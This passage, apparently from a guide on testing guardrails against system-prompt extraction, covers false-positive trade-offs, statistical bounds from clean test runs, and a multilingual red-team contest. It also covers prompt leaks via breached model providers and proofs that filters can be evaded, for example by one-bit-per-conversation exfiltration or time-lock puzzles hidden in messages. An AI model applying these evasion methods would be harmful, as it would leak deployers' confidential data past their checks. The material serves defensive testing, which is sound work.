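Choosing λ sensibly is hard without considering how rare attackers are. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, each session has one message, and all the harmless messages are borderline. Switching from "all must agree" to "any can block" would then prevent 0.72 leaks per 1,000 sessions and block about 370 more harmless sessions. The switch makes sense only if a leak is at least about 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless user. A leaked password may well be that bad, but a leaked rule about late fees probably isn't. If the harmless messages were ordinary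 rather than borderline, the switch would block far fewer users and be easier to justify.

A developer can also use a check that takes little compute to decide which messages need further checking. In the earlier example, the input check raised 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose that, instead of blocking those messages, the application lets the model answer and has a judge review the draft replies. If all 95 attempts produce leaks in the drafts, and the judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, it will block about 86 leaks and 50 harmless replies. Precision rises from 9% to 63%, while the share of attempts caught falls from 95% to 86%. This calculation assumes the two checks don't tend to make mistakes on the same messages. That is more plausible when the second check examines the reply, since a harmless question about passwords usually gets a harmless answer.

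### Ending a session after repeated flags

Attackers usually fail several times before they succeed, so a guardrail can count flags and end the session after too many. Pfister and colleagues tested this on the hardest cases, sessions in which the winning prompt got past every defence. They ran all the earlier prompts in those sessions through the defences. With the combined defence, ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

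That figure comes from replaying old sessions, whose players had no reason to avoid being flagged. A real attacker could get around the limit by opening a new session or account, as with AdvGuard.

The cost to users again depends on their messages. Pfister and colleagues assumed that the guardrail flags each harmless message independently with probability *f*. The chance that a user with *L* messages stays below a limit of *T* flags is then

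SCR = Σ C(L, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *L* messages. They averaged this over the range of session lengths in the game. Using the GPT-4o-mini rates for the combined defence, a session of ten ordinary messages has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags. For ten borderline messages, the chance is 67%.

False alarms are probably spread less evenly across real sessions than this model assumes. Someone preparing a lesson on password safety will ask many borderline questions, while most users will ask none. A limit of three flags would therefore hardly affect most people but could repeatedly lock out the same few users. Losing a whole conversation is also worse than losing one answer, so AdvGuard's false positive rate of up to 3.4% would be more serious under this limit than in a check that blocks single messages.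 The bank could pass the customer to a member of staff after the third flag instead of ending the conversation.

### Stricter rules for narrow applications

Much of this evidence comes from general chatbots, which have to accept almost any request. A bank's assistant doesn't need to explain ciphers or write poems, so the bank can block such requests without upsetting many customers. Narrower tasks also seem easier to defend. With GPT-4o-mini, Gandalf players beat an average of 1.50 levels per session against the general assistant, 1.12 against the wizard chatbot and 1.01 against the summariser. However, the researchers measured false positives only on the general assistant, so the trial doesn't show how often the defences blocked ordinary users of the other two.

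Kholkar and Ahuja trained separate classifiers for assistants that answer questions about programming, films and stocks. Each wrongly flagged at most about 2% of harmless requests that contained trigger words, and missed almost no attacks. General-purpose guards did far worse on the same test. The training and test messages came from the same generation process, so the classifiers would probably do worse on messages from real users. A developer with real messages from one application could train on those instead.

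Even in a narrow application, though, users' ordinary wording can trigger a filter. Gandalf's word filter would block any message from a bank customer who wrote that they had forgotten their password. In the wizard version, the filter blocked any message that didn't contain the word "wizard", which would stop a user from asking a follow-up question such as "How old was he?" The bank should test strict rules on its own customers' messages, including unusual ones, before assuming that the rules won't block anything customers need to say.

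It can also apply the strictest check only where a leak would matter. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in calls and other interactions, recommends this for high-value decisions because it raises the base rate among the cases checked. Suppose the bank's application adds the confidential fee rules to the prompt only when a customer mentions fees, which happens in a tenth of messages. Anyone trying to extract those rules then has to mention fees. If all 100 attempts fall among those 10,000 messages, the check from the earlier example would raise 99 false alarms instead of 999, and about half of its alarms would be real.

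## What a clean test run proves

Suppose Northgate Bank keeps its refund rule in the system prompt and relies on its checks to protect it. After the latest round of tightening, a tester sends 300 extraction attempts and none of them leaks. The bank would like to conclude that the prompt is safe, but that follows only if all of these are true:

- The attempts resemble the ones attackers will make.
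- The attempts are independent, so that each is a separate trial of the guardrail.
- The leak criterion misses nothing.
- The application stays as it was during the test.
- Replies are the only way for the prompt to get out.

### The bound from 300 attempts

Even then, a clean run wouldn't show that the leak rate is zero. If a share *p* of attempts leak, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a leak rate of 1%, a run of 300 would come out clean about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and with a higher rate less often. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For any clean run,

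Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this guardrail leaks less than 1% of the time.

A rate of 1% is bad news if the attacker is persistent. Someone with 100 independent tries would succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). The table gives the same calculation for other clean runs:

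| Clean attempts | Upper bound on leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 tries, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. But to keep the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the bank needs about 58 clean test attempts for every try the attacker gets. If it could limit attackers to five tries each, the 300 attempts it has already run would be enough.

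### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Most test sets contain many rewordings of a few ideas. Suppose the bank's 300 attempts are six ideas, each worded 50 ways, and that either every wording of an idea works or none does. Then the tester has run only six trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. At that rate, an attacker with five fresh ideas would succeed 92% of the time.

The bank could fairly reply that wordings don't stand or fall together so neatly. In its earlier run, 36 of 50 format requests leaked and 14 didn't. Survey statisticians handle partial dependence with an effective sample size:

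Effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of wordings per idea, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the bound is 5.7%.

The tester has to estimate ρ from a run that produced leaks, because every outcome in a clean run is the same. The bank's earlier run of 400 attempts had 40 leaks, 36 of them from one of eight families, which gives a ρ of about 0.64. If that value still applies, the 300 clean attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the bound is roughly 28%. Sending five wordings of each of 60 ideas would have been a much better use of 300 messages. A clean run would then have given a bound of 4.9%, even if the wordings of each idea always succeeded or failed together.

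Dependence between attempts also limits the attacker. Sending 100 rewordings of one idea may amount to only one try, so the 63% applies only if the attempts are as varied as the calculation assumes.

### Estimating which families are missing

All these bounds apply only to attempts from the same source as the test set, and attackers aren't limited to that source. In the study by Serpa and colleagues, more than half of the models that withstood the prepared techniques later leaked their system prompts.

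The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, helps to gauge how much a collection lacks. It gives the chance that the next attempt will belong to a family the tester has never seen:

Chance of a new family ≈ families seen exactly once / number of attempts

Suppose the bank finds 300 extraction attempts in its own logs and sorts them into families:

| Times the family appeared | Families | Attempts |
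|---|---|---|
| Once | 9 | 9 |
| Two to five | 6 | 21 |
| More than five | 7 | 270 |
| Total | 22 | 300 |

The estimated chance that the next attempt will belong to a new family is 9 out of 300, or 3%. This is because nine of the 300 attempts collected are the only members of their families, and any one of the 300, had it arrived last, would have looked new only if it was one of those nine. If 3% is right, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 attempts will belong to a new family. The estimate doesn't cover whether that attempt would get past the checks.

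The formula assumes that attempts arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, so it gives meaningless results for a test set that someone designed. Raccoon's collection has three attempts in each of 14 categories. No category appears only once, so the estimate is zero, although the collection clearly doesn't cover every possible trick.

Logs are better but not ideal. When the bank blocks requests for structured formats, the people who sent them will try something else, and one popular post can introduce a new trick overnight. The bank can also count only the attempts it recognised. A question about late fees that was really an extraction attempt is probably filed under ordinary messages, so 3% is likely too low. The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts attempts into families, since splitting families into smaller ones creates more families that appear only once.

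### Holding out a whole family

The tester can directly measure how well the rules work on unfamiliar attacks. The rule writer works without seeing one family of attacks, and the tester then runs the finished rules on that family. They repeat this for each family in turn.

Many developers use a random split instead. They shuffle all the attempts, write rules using 80% of them and test on the other 20%. With eight families of 50 attempts each, the test set contains about ten from each family, and the rule writer has already studied the other 40. Suppose the rules catch 95% of new wordings from families they were written for and 40% of attempts from any other family. Recall would be 95% on the random split and 40% on held-out families. PromptGuard's results on LeakAgent show that drops of this size do occur.

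Both figures can be useful. If 3% of next month's attempts come from new families, overall recall will be about 93% (0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 40%), so the random-split figure is quite a good estimate for ordinary traffic. But it badly overstates the rules' recall against someone who looks for a family the bank hasn't covered. A guardrail that protects a secret has to stop that person too, so the bank should report the held-out figure as well.

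How unfamiliar a held-out family is depends on how the tester sorts the attempts. If the tester files requests for two similar configuration formats as separate families, holding one out tests very little. Nayan and colleagues separated AdvGuard's test families by the method that produced the attempts, but different methods can use similar tricks, which is another reason to be cautious about AdvGuard's nearly perfect recall on held-out attacks.

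### The Singapore challenge

Testers can easily overlook languages other than English. AdvGuard's evaluation, for example, used only English prompts. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a contest that the Singapore government agency held in January 2026 to test for data leaks in other languages. More than 80 people from 14 countries had three hours to attack English and regional-language versions of seven simulated applications. The 12 regional languages included Khmer, Malay and Japanese. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 or AI Singapore's SEA-LION, and each contained a hidden string that the attackers had to obtain.

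The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with IMDA's four groups of attack described in plain terms:

| What the attempt exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise intent in some languages or dialects | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling, encoding or splitting of text | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Requests presented as technical or other tasks | 46% | 47% |

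IMDA concludes that developers can't rely on English safeguards in other languages. The encoding results strongly support this, but the last row shows almost no difference between languages, and attacks based on social conventions succeeded less often in regional languages. The English applications weren't very secure either. Nearly half of the first group of attacks succeeded against them, although the report praises them for recognising the intent behind those attacks.

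The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the same people attacked the same seven applications in both versions and could reuse tricks they had already discovered. Several applications kept the string in a file or behind a tool, so the rates cover more than system prompt extraction.

The individual cases are more useful for building a test set. One simple question extracted the string from an application on the first attempt when asked in Khmer, but took 58 attempts in English. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, but a Japanese tester succeeded with wording as formal as an official document. Vietnamese prompts that had worked on the Vietnamese applications were less successful on applications in other languages.

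A tester who machine-translated an English test set would probably have missed the Malay weakness. IMDA recommends having native speakers rewrite the attempts in each language's conversational style and adding messages that mix languages.

No test set can cover every language and register. An attacker can write to the bank in Khmer, even if no customer does, as long as the model understands it. But if the bank serves customers in only two languages, it can reduce what it has to test by blocking replies in any other, with little effect on its customers. It would still have to test whether replies that mix languages get past the filter.

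### Leaks that the criterion does not count

If the criterion detects only some leaks, the tester can divide the bound by the share it detects. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, the planted secret revealed 12 of the 20 leaks, or 60%, so the 1% bound would become about 1.7%, a fairly small correction.

That correction assumes the guardrail hasn't changed the mix of leaks. If its output check blocks every reply that contains the planted secret, a criterion that searches for the same secret will always find nothing. The zero that Deep and colleagues reported had a similar problem.

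In one application in the Singapore contest, the hidden password was "sunflower". When an attacker asked in English for hints, the application refused to reveal the password but said that it was connected with growth and beauty and suggested thinking about what a gardener might grow. IMDA recorded this as no leak, which is correct under the contest's rules because the attacker still didn't have the exact string. But with those hints, anyone could guess the password by trying a short list of flowers.

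The remedy is to score replies with a different method from the guardrail's and to check that method against known leaks, including translations and strong hints. Testers then have a measured error rate instead of an assumption that the scoring works, though they still can't prove that it catches every leak.

### Changes after the test

A clean result applies only to the model, system prompt and rules that were tested. Any of them can change the next day, and the provider may change the model without telling the bank. Raccoon's results for different releases of GPT-3.5 show that an update can make extraction much easier or much harder.

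Even the choice of secret may affect the result. IMDA reports that the same Khmer question leaked the hidden string from one copy of an application but not from another that differed only in the string. It attributes this to how the model splits unfamiliar text into pieces. Chance could also explain it, because the model's replies vary and the example shows only one reply from each copy. Either way, a test with one planted secret doesn't establish that a different secret is equally safe.

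The tester should repeat the test, and most of the work can be automated. IMDA suggests testing after updates as well as before release. If the application assembles its prompt from templates and retrieved passages, the tester should also use a range of real assembled prompts, since the 300 attempts may all have been run against the same one.

### Prompts that leak through suppliers

A chat test checks only whether the assistant's replies reveal the system prompt. The application also sends that prompt, with every message, to the company that runs the model, and someone at that company or along the way could read it without asking the assistant anything.

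In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer of the security company Dragos, reports investigating this route by planting secrets in two million prompts and finding three breached providers. The secrets included access keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords and unique web addresses, according to Faisal (2026) in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider, so when someone used one, the team could tell which prompt had leaked and through which provider.

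*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three breached hosting companies knew about the attackers until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

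Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes marketplaces where the cheapest seller handles each request. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on request logging. Some sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the test servers named in the prompts.

Privacy settings were also unreliable. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, separately acknowledged that its security monitoring had recorded web addresses from such requests and visited some of them. It said that, apart from those visits, it found no disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it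 checked.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how the company, a large intermediary that passes requests to many model providers, responded to the incidents. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "Zero Data Retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Moore's study doesn't estimate how likely any particular system prompt is to leak, which depends on the suppliers a developer uses. It also detects only people who try the keys left as bait. A competitor who copied a prompt to study its wording would have no reason to try them, so more people could be reading prompts than Dragos caught.

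A developer can reasonably treat compromised infrastructure as a matter for supplier contracts and ordinary security, not guardrail testing. Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude it from the attacks AdvGuard is meant to stop. But a developer who leaves it out can't cite a clean test run as proof that the prompt is safe, because the test only covers whether users can get the prompt by chatting.

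To monitor this route, Dragos recommends that developers put a fake credential in the text their application sends and treat any use of it as a security incident. Using fewer intermediaries also helps. A no-retention setting is weaker protection, since attackers stole some requests that carried one. Moore, quoted by Constantin, says a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

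### Whether a filter can be complete

More testing could narrow most of these gaps, but some researchers argue that no filter can close them all. Their proofs concern harmful content, and only parts of them apply to system prompts.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that sees only the model's reply. Their argument has three steps:

1. A disguised version of forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can reverse the disguise.
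2. The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
3. For any harmless reply, some disguise would turn a forbidden text into exactly that reply.

The filter can't detect which code the user has in mind. Any reply might therefore be forbidden, so the filter has to block every reply or none. At Northgate Bank, for instance, "Your statement is ready" could be a code for the refund rule.

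That example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the attacker would have to know the refund rule already to invent a code in which an ordinary sentence stands for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would need a general method, such as a cipher. A cipher usually produces text that looks nothing like a bank's normal replies, and the bank could block it for that reason alone.

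The other argument avoids this problem. Suppose the filter permits only two replies. An attacker can assign 0 to one and 1 to the other, then have the model reveal the hidden text one binary digit per conversation. The refund rule, "Refund a late fee only if the customer asks twice", has 49 characters, so at eight digits per character, extracting it takes 392 conversations.

The model has to follow the instructions accurately each time. Glukhov and colleagues thought in 2023 that GPT-4 would struggle with this, but a current model that can run code could probably do it. The input check also has to let the request through 392 times. The strict version of their proof doesn't cover a check that reads the request along with the reply, although they expect such a check to remain vulnerable to attacks spread over several conversations.

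Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a different argument about input checks. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain attacks from innocent messages. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

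where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, a solver has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides the exponent, 2^10 or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keeps the remainder, 4. The answer is then 2^4, or 16. With large primes and a large *t*, this shortcut saves a great deal of work.

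The attacker encrypts an instruction with a key that is the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the message from an ordinary one.

This proof needs a model built to look for hidden puzzles, a setup that Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model but doesn't show that the bank's model has this weakness. A more ordinary version of the problem is a message in a code that the model can read but a small classifier can't.

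The obvious remedy is a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to make sure the filter was trustworthy, and that the filter might as well replace the model. This objection is weaker for the bank, which mainly worries that users will manipulate its model. The bank could have a second copy of the model check each message, if it were willing to pay for the extra computation.

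Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, including some that run longer than the model, but it covers only outputs whose harm is hard to judge. They point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A word-for-word copy of the bank's prompt is easy to recognise because the bank has the original. Glukhov and colleagues' argument is more relevant to heavily disguised copies, which are not easy to recognise.

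The US standards agency NIST describes a related proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, which builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The proof implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. The bank can't learn from the proof whether an attacker would need ten attempts or ten billion to find such a prompt. Testing can provide some evidence about that, limited by the testers' ideas and budget.

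Ball and colleagues' proofs cover only filters outside the model, so they don't rule out safeguards built into its training or internal workings. Glukhov and colleagues suggest limiting the assistant to pre-approved replies, which would make it much less useful. Even then, customers could infer the refund rule from which reply they get.

They also recommend access controls, which limit what information each part of a system may receive. Moving the refund rule into the bank's own software would be one such control. The model would then never receive the rule, so no attack on the model, however disguised, could extract it.
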